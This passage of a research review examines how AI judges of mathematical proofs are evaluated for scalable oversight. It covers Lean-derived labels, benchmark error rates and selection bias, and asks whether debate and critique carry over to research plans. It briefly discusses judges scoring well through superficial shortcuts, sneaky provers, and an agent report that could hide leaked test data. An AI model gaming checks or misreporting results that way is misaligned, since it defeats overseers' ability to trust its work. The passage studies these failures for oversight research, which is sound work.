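Failure to formalize a proof becomes more informative as translators improve. This applies only to proofs that someone has tried to formalize, so an experimenter needs a record of the attempts as well as the finished Lean files.

### When to trust a partial result

Bourigault and colleagues also tested when a successful Lean proof is good evidence for an answer. They had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 378 problems with short answers. Their system grouped equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and tried to prove the four most common answers to each problem.

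They call the share of solutions whose answer has a Lean proof "proved coverage". Suppose 20 solutions give the answer 12, 7 give 15 and 5 give 18. If only the answer 15 has a Lean proof, proved coverage is 7/32, or 22%. Their "formal margin" is the share of solutions giving the most common proved answer minus the share giving the most common unproved one. Here it is 7/32 − 20/32, or −41%, which is a reason to distrust the proof.

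| Proved coverage | Problems | Problems with any proof | How often the most common proved answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 283 | 10 | 20% |
| 25% to 50% | 6 | 6 | 33% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 75% or more | 85 | 85 | 96% |

Lean could prove a wrong answer because the formal statement often left out the problem. For one problem with the answer 129, the Lean statement was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129. Replacing 129 with 130 would give an equally provable statement. Bourigault and colleagues estimate from a manual audit of 45 examples that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. An automated check had classified 74% as true and nontrivial.

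The 20% in the first row comes from only ten problems, so it is very uncertain. Lean explains only part of the 96%, because most of the 32 solutions agree when proved coverage is high, and the most common answer was right 91% of the time even without Lean. A rule that used only the model's confidence accepted about 89% of the test problems and was right on 97% of those.

The researchers then looked for a rule that would accept some of the proved answers and abstain on the rest. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. The rule has cutoffs for proved coverage, the margin, and the share of solutions whose answers reached a well-formed Lean statement. They tested 125 combinations of cutoffs on 151 problems with known answers.

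With so many combinations, one could easily look good by luck. The stricter of their two methods therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of a misleading result among all 125, which leaves 0.04% for each. If a rule accepts m answers and none is wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is

1 − α^(1/m),

where α is the permitted chance of a misleading result. For a limit of 15%, a single rule with α = 0.05 needs 19 accepted answers without a mistake. With α = 0.0004, it needs 49. But Lean had proved an answer for only 28% of the problems, or about 42 out of 151. The strict method accordingly accepted nothing in any of 20 random divisions of the data.

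The other method chooses the cutoffs on a separate set of 76 problems and tests only that choice on the 151. It found an acceptable rule in 12 of the 20 divisions. The resulting rules accepted about 21% of the test problems, with 93% accuracy.

A better translator mattered more than the choice of method. Switching to a model specialized in Lean proofs raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%. The strict method then succeeded in 17 of 20 divisions, and its rules accepted about 48% of the test problems with 98% accuracy. A larger model from the same family reached only 64%, so size alone didn't help.

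These percentages come from small models and short answers, so they can't be used to predict error rates for research proofs, but the same calculation applies. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, an experimenter would need experts to check 299 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes. The guarantee covers only labels that the rule accepts, and Bourigault and colleagues warn that it fails if later problems come from a different population from the ones used to set the rule.

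### Counting the Lean code in OpenAI's release

OpenAI's October release shows how incomplete formalization can be in research mathematics, although published counts of its Lean code differ. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for about 42% of the results. In his post on Xena, Buzzard writes that around 45% of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code, but he also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), an article on a French news site, reports 162 verified manuscripts out of 722, or 22%.

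The lowest figure probably mixes two units, papers and families. OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 families of related results, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, marks Lean code by family. For example, one family has a single Lean badge but includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, and separate papers on Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and Min-UnCut. The badge doesn't show how many of these papers the Lean code covers.

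If 162 is the number of families with Lean code, then 44% of the 372 families have it. At the average of 1.9 papers per family, those families would contain about 314 papers, close to Buzzard's figures. OpenAI's release note gives no total to check this against. It mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and OpenAI promises to add more, so the count also depends on the date.

Some of the Lean code, including the roughly 38 cases that Buzzard counted, doesn't state the main theorem of its paper. For example, Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even the corollary an impressive achievement, but an experimenter couldn't use it to label the main argument, because a corollary can be true when a more general theorem is false.

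Removing those 38 leaves about 252 of the 290 formalizations, which would cover 35% of the papers if each belongs to a different paper. Even 35% is an upper estimate of the share of papers whose written argument could be labeled, because a Lean proof can differ from the written one, as it did in the Navier–Stokes case.

OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But a paper may lack Lean code only because its formalization was unfinished. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection while some formalizations were incomplete. Readers can't tell from missing Lean code whether an attempt failed, was still running or had never begun.

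### Three withdrawals and one sign error

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, which might suggest that formalized papers are more reliable.

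The three failed papers are very weak evidence for this, because they all failed for the same reason and so count as one error. If 42–45% of the papers had Lean code and errors were equally common in the rest, a single error would fall in an unformalized paper 55–58% of the time. If Lean code guaranteed a correct paper, the error would always fall in an unformalized one. The observation therefore favors the guarantee over no effect by less than two to one. The probability of such a pattern arising by chance would drop below 5% only with six independent errors, all in unformalized papers.

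Even six errors could be misleading, because readers may look harder for mistakes in papers without Lean code, particularly after OpenAI's warning. A paper's subject could also affect both how likely it is to contain an error and how likely it is to be formalized. One of the withdrawn papers concerns a case of the Hodge conjecture, about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional abelian varieties. Mathlib lacks many of the definitions needed in that area, so the paper might well have had no Lean code even if it had been correct.

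The withdrawals also don't show that unformalized papers are usually wrong. Only three of roughly 400 papers were withdrawn, less than 1%. The true error rate could be much higher, since readers found these errors within a day and may find others later. If serious errors were as common as in the earlier search of unrefereed papers, which found them in 6%, about 24 of these 400 would have one.

The 14 papers that Leech and colleagues reported as repaired could be more informative than the withdrawals if someone sorted them by whether they had Lean code and whether the repair changed the mathematics or only the wording. A mathematical repair to a paper with a complete Lean proof would be especially useful, because it would show that an error had remained in the text despite the formalization.

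### Proofs that suit the library

If an experimenter leaves out the unlabeled proofs, the judge's score applies only to the proofs that someone managed to formalize. Suppose 40% of the proofs have labels and the judge is right on 90% of them. Its accuracy on the whole collection could be anywhere from 36%, if it is wrong on all the unlabeled proofs, to 96%, if it is right on all of them. These extremes are unlikely, but the labeled proofs alone can't rule them out.

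The judge will probably do worse on the rest. A proof is easier both to formalize and to judge if it is short, spells out its steps and uses definitions already in Mathlib. A judge can often test a doubtful step in a proof about finite graphs by drawing a graph with five or six points, but may need weeks to learn the definitions in a proof about Weil classes before testing anything.

The benefit of an oversight method could also differ between formalized and unformalized proofs. If a critic points out that an inequality fails at n = 3, the judge can check this in a minute. But if the critic objects that a geometric construction isn't well defined, the judge may be unable to tell whether the objection is right. Critique might therefore improve accuracy by ten points on the formalized proofs and by almost nothing on the unformalized ones.

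Selection also affects which flaws enter the answer key. In the example of 1,000 proofs, suppose Lean finds a counterexample to a step in 60 of the 180 flawed proofs that the translator couldn't complete. The key then lists 580 proofs as sound, including the 20 silent repairs, and 60 as flawed, leaving the other 360 unlabeled. A judge who accepts everything judges 80% of all the proofs correctly but scores 91% against this key.

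Reporting false acceptances separately would expose that judge, but it wouldn't show how judges handle flaws missing from the answer key. The 60 flawed proofs in the key all have a step with a counterexample. Many of the 120 unlabeled flawed proofs may instead have gaps that no counterexample can reveal. If a judge catches 90% of the false steps but only 30% of the gaps, scoring it against the key will show only the 90%.

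OpenAI's papers were already a selected set before anyone wrote the Lean code. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results. The unpublished attempts probably include many convincing but flawed proofs, which are the most useful kind for testing judges. An experiment using only the published papers would have few flawed proofs, and even fewer labeled ones.

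### Choosing which proofs to formalize

An experimenter can reduce these problems by choosing the proofs before learning which ones can be translated into Lean. The experimenter would start with a complete list, such as every proof a model attempted in a given month, including those its developer rejected, then group the proofs by field and length and draw some at random from each group. Every selected proof would get the same translation budget and stay in the study even if the translation failed.

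For each failed formalization, the experimenter should record whether the library lacked a definition, the statement didn't compile, or the search ran out of time. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the unlabeled proofs were mostly in one field or mostly too long for the budget.

The next step is to spend much more on a random sample of the failures. Choosing the failures that look easiest to rescue would bring the selection problem back. Suppose 400 of 1,000 proofs get labels in the first round, and the judge is right on 90% of them. The experimenter picks 60 of the other 600 at random, pays people to write missing definitions and gives the agents a larger budget. Experts settle whatever remains. If the judge is right on 42 of the 60, or 70%, the estimated accuracy on the whole collection is

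0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%.

The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is much better than a range from 36% to 96%. But the 60 proofs would include some of the hardest in the collection, in fields where few experts are available. The experimenter would still need those experts, but for far fewer proofs.

An easier check is to sort the labeled proofs by how much work they took to translate. If the judge's accuracy falls steadily from proofs that took an hour to proofs that took a week, it is probably lower still on proofs that no agent could translate. Constant accuracy would be encouraging but less conclusive, because agents can fail to translate even a short argument if a definition is missing.

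Planted flaws can't show how judges perform where the library is missing, because the sound originals have to be proofs that Lean can handle.

OpenAI has promised to add more Lean code, so judges could rule now on papers that have none, and the experimenter could score the rulings as the formalizations arrive. The labels wouldn't exist yet, so the judges couldn't have seen them. If the judges did worse on these papers than on papers that had Lean code from the start, that would be direct evidence that the proofs formalized early tend to be easier to judge. The experimenter would still have to pay experts to check a random sample of the papers that never get a formalization.

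## How judges of written proofs have scored

Most studies compare the judge's verdicts with experts' grades, because experts can grade proofs that nobody has formalized. Others plant errors in correct solutions and test whether the judge detects them. Nearly all the judges are language models, usually from 2025 or early 2026. None of the studies scores a judge of written proofs against labels derived from Lean, but they give some idea of how often judges accept flawed proofs.

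### Olympiad proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Five experts scored the solutions from 0 to 7. On the 41% of solutions that more than one expert scored, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Six models then scored the same prose. In some runs they also had a correct solution and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them. Here are the results for four of the models, in points.

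| Judge | Average error without help | Average overscoring without help | Average error with solution and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.58 | 1.36 |

All six models graded too generously when they had neither a marking scheme nor a correct solution. The scheme made much more difference than the solution. DeepSeek-R1's average error fell from 2.84 points to 2.74 with only the solution, and to 1.30 with only the scheme. Nobody has a marking scheme for a new proof of an open problem, so the results without either aid better indicate how these models would do as overseers.

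Ma and colleagues also used their best judge, which combines several runs, to choose the best of 16 attempts at each problem. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 if experts had chosen and 2.48 for a judge that only marked proofs right or wrong. A judge can therefore be useful for choosing among proofs even if it is not reliable enough to certify one.

Newer models still disagree with experts more than experts disagree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. It equals 1 for identical grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' agreement with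 each other was 0.76. No model's agreement with the experts reached 0.70 when the model was given a reference solution and marking scheme, or exceeded 0.53 when it was given neither.

Combining judges reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three cheap open-weight models judge 1,000 solutions that humans had graded, giving the models a correct proof and a rubric for each. Even under the strictest rule, which required all three models to accept a solution, human graders had passed only 85.5% of the accepted solutions, so about one acceptance in seven was wrong. More expensive models might not have done much better, because in a sample of 200 solutions, two of the cheap judges were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

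### University mathematics

Miranda criticized QEDBench for testing a task that Lean does automatically. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems in ten university subjects, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows minor gaps in the explanation. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven models then graded the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had refined.

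| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because many of its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections canceled out. Averages were similarly misleading in *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory benchmark. Experts marked 81% of GPT-5's graduate-level answers correct and an AI judge marked 82% correct, but the judge's agreement with individual experts was mostly moderate.

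Some of the false acceptances in QEDBench may be disagreements about how serious a flaw is, since a proof that the experts scored 0.75 counts as flawed. But a proof with that score can contain a fatal gap, such as showing that a sequence of functions converges at each point separately when the argument needs it to converge at a common rate everywhere. The judges were also just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked only for a pass or a fail.

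The judges' errors varied by subject. Judges tended to be too generous in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, some were too harsh and rejected proofs for omitting standard steps, though experts accept such omissions. Researchers comparing subjects could mistake these differences in grading for differences in how well an oversight method works.

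All the models that ProofBench and QEDBench tested as judges now have newer successors, and neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the error rates are results for particular older models. ProofBench's results on writing proofs are clearly out of date. In 2025 even the best models earned 6 or more points on fewer than 30% of its problems, but the agent system Aleph has since solved nearly all of PutnamBench in Lean.

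### Seven acceptances, all wrong

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) describes a test that shows how a fairly accurate judge can be useless. GPT-5 graded 48 written proofs of the two hardest of the paper's problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A much weaker model had written the proofs, and all 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 correctly rejected 41 but accepted the other seven, so every proof it accepted was wrong.

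None of the 48 proofs was correct. The judge rejected 41 of them, so it was right 85% of the time, but all 7 proofs it accepted were wrong. Whenever correct proofs are rare, a judge can similarly be right about most proofs even though many of those it accepts are wrong.

Suppose a judge accepts every correct proof and 7 in every 48 flawed ones. If a fraction p of the proofs is correct, the share of its acceptances that are right is

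p / (p + (1 − p) × 7/48).

| Correct proofs out of 1,000 | Accuracy | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 93% | 500 | 73 | 87% |
| 100 | 87% | 100 | 131 | 43% |
| 10 | 86% | 10 | 144 | 6% |

The judge's accuracy hardly changes between the last two rows, but its acceptances go from being right almost half the time to rarely being right.

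GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the flawed proofs in QEDBench, but about 83% of its acceptances were right because most of the proofs were sound. If only one proof in ten were correct, the same error rates would make only 21% of its acceptances right. For 90% to be right in that case, a judge could accept at most about 1.2% of the flawed proofs. Correct proofs may well be that rare in research. OpenAI's October release had roughly one group of results for every eleven problems that the company reportedly gave its model.

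Mahdavi and colleagues tried to fix GPT-5's mistakes by giving it a correct solution and, separately, by taking a majority vote over five judgments. Neither helped. If each judgment had an independent 7-in-48 chance of wrongly accepting a proof, the vote should have cut the expected number of wrong acceptances from seven to about one. The vote's failure suggests that GPT-5 kept missing the same flaws. The 48 proofs covered only two problems, so 7 in 48 is a poor estimate of GPT-5's error rate on other proofs, and newer models may do better.

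The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Mahdavi and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, three prompts for judging a set of 204 olympiad proofs. With a general prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strictest prompt, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of the proofs it accepted were correct. If an experiment gave the judge new instructions along with a debate, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for the effect of the debate.

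### Good scores without understanding

A judge can also score well without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on a widely used set of AI-written proofs with human labels. They wrote a rule that marks a proof wrong if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise marks it correct only if the proof contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1.

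The rule works because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, whose proofs were correct more often, separated sections with three hyphens. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text scored 75%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%.

Training can reward the same shortcuts. When the researchers trained Qwen3-30B on human verdicts, it became better at grading proofs. But they also tested it on solutions to problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions had the right answer. Among the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer didn't clearly improve. They suspect it had mostly learned to recognize badly written proofs, such as those with missing justifications.

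The human labels have errors too. The researchers cite an estimate that this set's labelers were right about 90% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, agreed with their labels 88% of the time, so scores on this set can hardly show whether another judge is better. Correct formal labels could help, particularly if the experimenter pairs each sound proof with a flawed copy in the same style.

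### Planted and annotated errors

FindTheFlaws, a dataset Recchia and colleagues built for oversight research, includes a balanced set of theorem-based questions with 95 correct and 95 flawed solutions, all in prose. The dataset labels the first wrong step in each flawed solution. In the version published in 2026, they tested models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

The judges' verdicts were scored with F1, which combines the share of acceptances that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. A judge that accepted every solution would score 0.67, and the best model scored 0.87. The model that was best at finding the first error found it in 87% of the flawed solutions. On a harder set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but worse at identifying the error, a difference that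 verdicts alone would not have shown.

The planted errors in these solutions lead to wrong final answers, so a judge can often reject a flawed solution by solving the problem independently. That wouldn't work on a flawed proof of a true theorem, such as the one by the student who wrote both even numbers as 2k. The closest test in FindTheFlaws uses explanations that correctly classify a computer program as right or wrong, but for bad reasons. The best model identified the problem with the explanation in only 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. The low human score suggests that some of the labels were ambiguous, but the result still gives us reason to expect flawed proofs of true theorems to be especially hard to judge.

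Planted errors can be too easy to catch or unrealistic. On Ospanov and colleagues' olympiad solutions, models agreed with the labels less often when people had planted the errors than when Claude Opus 4.6 had. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of errors in research papers, warns that inserted errors can be unlike those that occur in practice. It adds that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since both may involve only a couple of symbols.

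Real errors avoid this problem but are harder to collect. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on proofs from withdrawn machine learning papers. Of the 17 proofs in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, the model gave 12 a severity score of at least 5 out of 10. It also scored 2 of the 13 proofs that reviewers had described as correct at least that high. So a fairly recent model missed 5 real flaws, though the sample is too small for a precise rate.

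Judges in that test had to assess how hard the worst flaw would be to repair. Under the instructions, a counterexample to a single step wasn't enough, because the step could be replaced. That is a sensible way to decide whether a paper's result can be saved, but an experimenter testing whether the written argument works needs a judge who rejects a flawed proof even if the flaw is easy to repair.

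In a larger test with planted errors, the judges read Lean code instead of prose. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of correct and wrong Lean proofs, 50 for each of five ways of producing the wrong one. One method changes a single detail of a verified proof, such as which hypothesis a step uses. Another adds comments defending the mistakes in a failed proof. For the other three, the researchers asked a model to write a Python program instead of a Lean proof, a proof with a typical AI mistake, or a long, impressive-looking proof that fails.

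Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct proof a higher score in 70.1% of the pairs. When it saw both proofs together, it picked the correct one in both orders in 59.8% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Models trained to write Lean proofs did much worse, scoring at most 24.4% on the second test, so being able to find proofs evidently doesn't make a model good at judging them. The researchers had used Claude Opus 4.5 to prepare the wrong proofs, so its score may not be typical of models of similar ability.

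The labels for the Lean pairs are very reliable, because the kernel accepted every correct proof and rejected every wrong one. But some of the errors could not occur in prose, such as giving a number the wrong type. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the same models would judge a written proof.

### Giving the judge evidence from Lean

*FaithSieve* uses Lean to help a judge find the first wrong step in a written proof, and the judge's answers are compared with those of human experts.

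1. A language model splits each written step into smaller inferences without correcting anything. For each inference, it records what the proof has established so far and what remains to be shown.
2. The model rates how suspicious each inference looks, from 0 to 1. The system concentrates on the earliest one above 0.6 and a few before it, because checking every inference in Lean would cost too much.
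3. It writes out what each of these inferences has to establish. If the proof splits into cases, for instance, the cases must cover every possibility.
4. It translates that claim into Lean and scores the translation for faithfulness. Translations with low scores go back for revision.
5. A prover tries to prove the claim if it looks right, or to refute it if it looks wrong. If the prover runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

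The system names the earliest step with a reliable refutation. If there isn't one, the language model weighs the remaining evidence and decides.

The faithfulness score is

√(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Take the student's inference that two even numbers can both be written as 2k. A translator that quietly used k and m would keep the premises but change the conclusion. If the scores were 1 for the premises, 0.25 for the conclusion and 0.5 for the overall meaning, the total would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The system would send the translation back before Lean could confirm a claim that the student never made.

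The main test used 350 olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. Each version's score was the percentage of proofs it judged correctly, which for a flawed proof included identifying the first wrong step.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the prose alone | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small inferences, no Lean | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Full system with a looser faithfulness filter | 70.9% | 70.9% |
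| Full system without the small inferences | 60.9% | 62.3% |

Evidence from Lean clearly helped GPT-5.4, but only with a strict filter. With a looser filter, the system did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 alone, presumably because it accepted Lean proofs of claims that weren't in the text. Most of Qwen's improvement came from splitting the proof into small inferences. With the full system, the much smaller Qwen slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 alone, which is what scalable oversight is supposed to achieve.

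The gain was smaller for verdicts alone. GPT-5.4's accuracy at telling sound proofs from flawed ones rose from 88.3% to 93.7%. On 200 university-level problems, it rose from 87.0% to 92.5%.

Splitting a proof into steps doesn't always make judging more accurate. When Mahdavi and colleagues had a model judge each step and accept a proof only if every step passed, it rejected many more correct proofs and became less accurate overall. *FaithSieve* avoids some of these false rejections by treating a failed proof attempt as inconclusive.

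GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote all the proofs in both sets, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder to find. The researchers also left geometry and combinatorics for future work.

### Debate and critique on proofs

Debate has been tested much less on proofs. According to Recchia and colleagues, the best-known early experiments mostly used questions about short stories. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic, and generally found debate better than consultancy. But only one of its datasets, a synthetically modified logic set, had labels for where the errors were, so it is hard to tell whether debaters on the mathematics questions found real flaws or were merely persuasive.

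Results for AI judges also depend on the model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

Studies of prover-verifier games have a similar gap. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school math problems, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also used problems that end in a short answer rather than proofs. In an experiment on proofs, the "sneaky" prover would often have to defend a true theorem with a bad argument, and a verifier trained to spot wrong answers might miss the flaw.

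Ospanov and colleagues tested a grading method on their olympiad solutions that is the closest thing to a debate on written proofs. A model argues for each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judges how fair each grade is. It returns most often to grades it has rated highly or seldom considered. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.63 with this method, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement was 0.66 with both methods. The result may not apply to debates between rival models about a new proof, because the method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, and one model plays every role.

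At least one small trial has tested critique on research mathematics. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system in which critics review proposed solutions to open problems before human referees see them. The critics helped keep out wrong solutions on almost all the problems. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier attempts accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a critic that started fresh each time rejected them all. Experimenters should therefore be careful about letting a judge see how a proof developed.

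The critics also made two serious mistakes. On one problem, they kept rejecting a solution that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. On another, a critic accepted a solution that relied on a technical claim its cited references didn't prove. When the researchers later gave this solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the full extent of the gap only after receiving a human solution.

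*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for critics. Each objection must come with evidence that a judge can check within a fixed budget, such as a counterexample or a contradiction. The critic can also point to a major claim that has no justification. A counterexample may take a minute to check, but the judge would have had to read the cited papers to confirm that the technical claim had no support.

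## Do results on proofs carry over to other work?

AI developers mostly need oversight for work that Lean can't check, such as research plans, experiments and long reports. A method that helps people judge proofs could fail on this work if it depends on a property of proofs that this work lacks.

### What proofs have and other work may lack

Once the experimenter has decided how large a gap to allow, a written proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't. Research plans have no such standard. Two well-informed people can rank the same plans differently, because one plan may be more likely to work while another would matter more if it worked. A single valid objection can also be enough to reject a proof, whereas every plan has weaknesses. A judge who learned on proofs to reject after the first valid objection would reject nearly every plan, and a critic trained to find such objections would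 be little help in choosing between two imperfect plans.

Debate on a proof can narrow to one step because the judge can check that step without checking the others, but experimental evidence often has to be weighed as a whole. Suppose twenty studies find that a drug works, but all of them measured success with the same blood test. If the test is misleading, all twenty are wrong. In a debate that narrowed to one study, the judge could correctly find that the researchers had followed their methods and still count the twenty studies as independent evidence, when together they are closer to one piece of evidence.

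A flaw in a proof is usually at a particular step, so a critic can point to it. A literature review can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, by leaving out studies that found no effect. A critic trained to name the first wrong step would find none in such a review. If training rewarded only objections that the judge could confirm quickly, the critic might learn to report misquoted figures and ignore omissions.

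A judge can also check a proof without observing the world. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method halves a model's rate of deception, but the test questions had leaked into the training data. The report may be internally consistent, and the judge would need the logs or a second experiment to find the problem. Debaters who had practiced only on proofs would be good at arguing from the text but wouldn't have learned which measurement to ask for.

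Despite these differences, proofs can be harder to oversee than other work in some respects. According to the theorems on debate, a long proof is difficult because one wrong step can ruin it, while a claim with plenty of independent evidence can still be well supported despite several errors. A method that fails on 400-step proofs could therefore still work well on claims about a drug tested in many unrelated trials.

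### Judging research plans

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

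Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time. The other models scored close to chance, the lowest at about 41%. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so doing well on those tests evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will agree with researchers about plans.

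Researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other. They agreed with the other pair's preferences 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterward. Discussion increased agreement only when researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
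| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question behind it | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A critic could settle disagreements that come from misreading by pointing to a passage, and those that come from gaps in knowledge by pointing to a paper. These two kinds make up about a quarter of the disagreements and are the most like a mistake in a proof. An experiment might settle disagreements that come from different expectations, but people might still weigh importance and novelty differently even with perfect information.

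*TASTE* can't show whether debate or critique carries over from proofs, because the models judged the proposals without either. It also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The sample is small, so the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. A model that guessed would score below 50% about half the time, so a score slightly below chance means very little.

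Some of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the test. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. If the 69% and the overall 60% come from the same setup, Fable 5 was right on only about a quarter of the remaining 18 pairs. A judge that consistently applied the wrong standard would be expected to produce this pattern, and better instructions might fix the problem.

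Models have done much better at research when an experiment gives them a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In another study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in models' behavior, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

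Both studies tested how well models do research, not how well judges evaluate it. Still, they suggest that whether work has a measurable result may matter more than whether it is mathematics. Work without a clear measure remains difficult even for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

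### Simulated arguments of any size

Experiments with real judges need questions that someone can already answer, and the theorems on debate depend on assumptions that are hard to confirm for real work. Synthetic scalable oversight, proposed in 2026, is meant to avoid both problems by replacing the argument with a random graph. The experimenter can make the graph as large as necessary and still know every answer.

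In the researchers' model of mathematics, each theorem has two points on a graph, one for true and one for false. The links record how much proving one point would help an agent prove another. A program sets in advance which theorems are true, hides this from the agents and makes some of the theorems targets. At each step, an agent sees a few theorems and can try to prove one, conjecture a new one or estimate whether one is true. It can also publish its findings. No agent reads or writes real mathematics, because the program uses the links to determine whether an attempted proof succeeds.

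The agents can therefore be tiny, with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and the researchers can run dozens of complete training runs in minutes on a machine with eight graphics processors. This speed let them compare ways of rewarding agents for working together. One rule rewarded every agent when any of them proved a target, another used a prediction market, and a third rewarded any proof at all. A search through about 4,000 other rules found one that beat all three. That rule is a small neural network, so people may have trouble working out why it is better.

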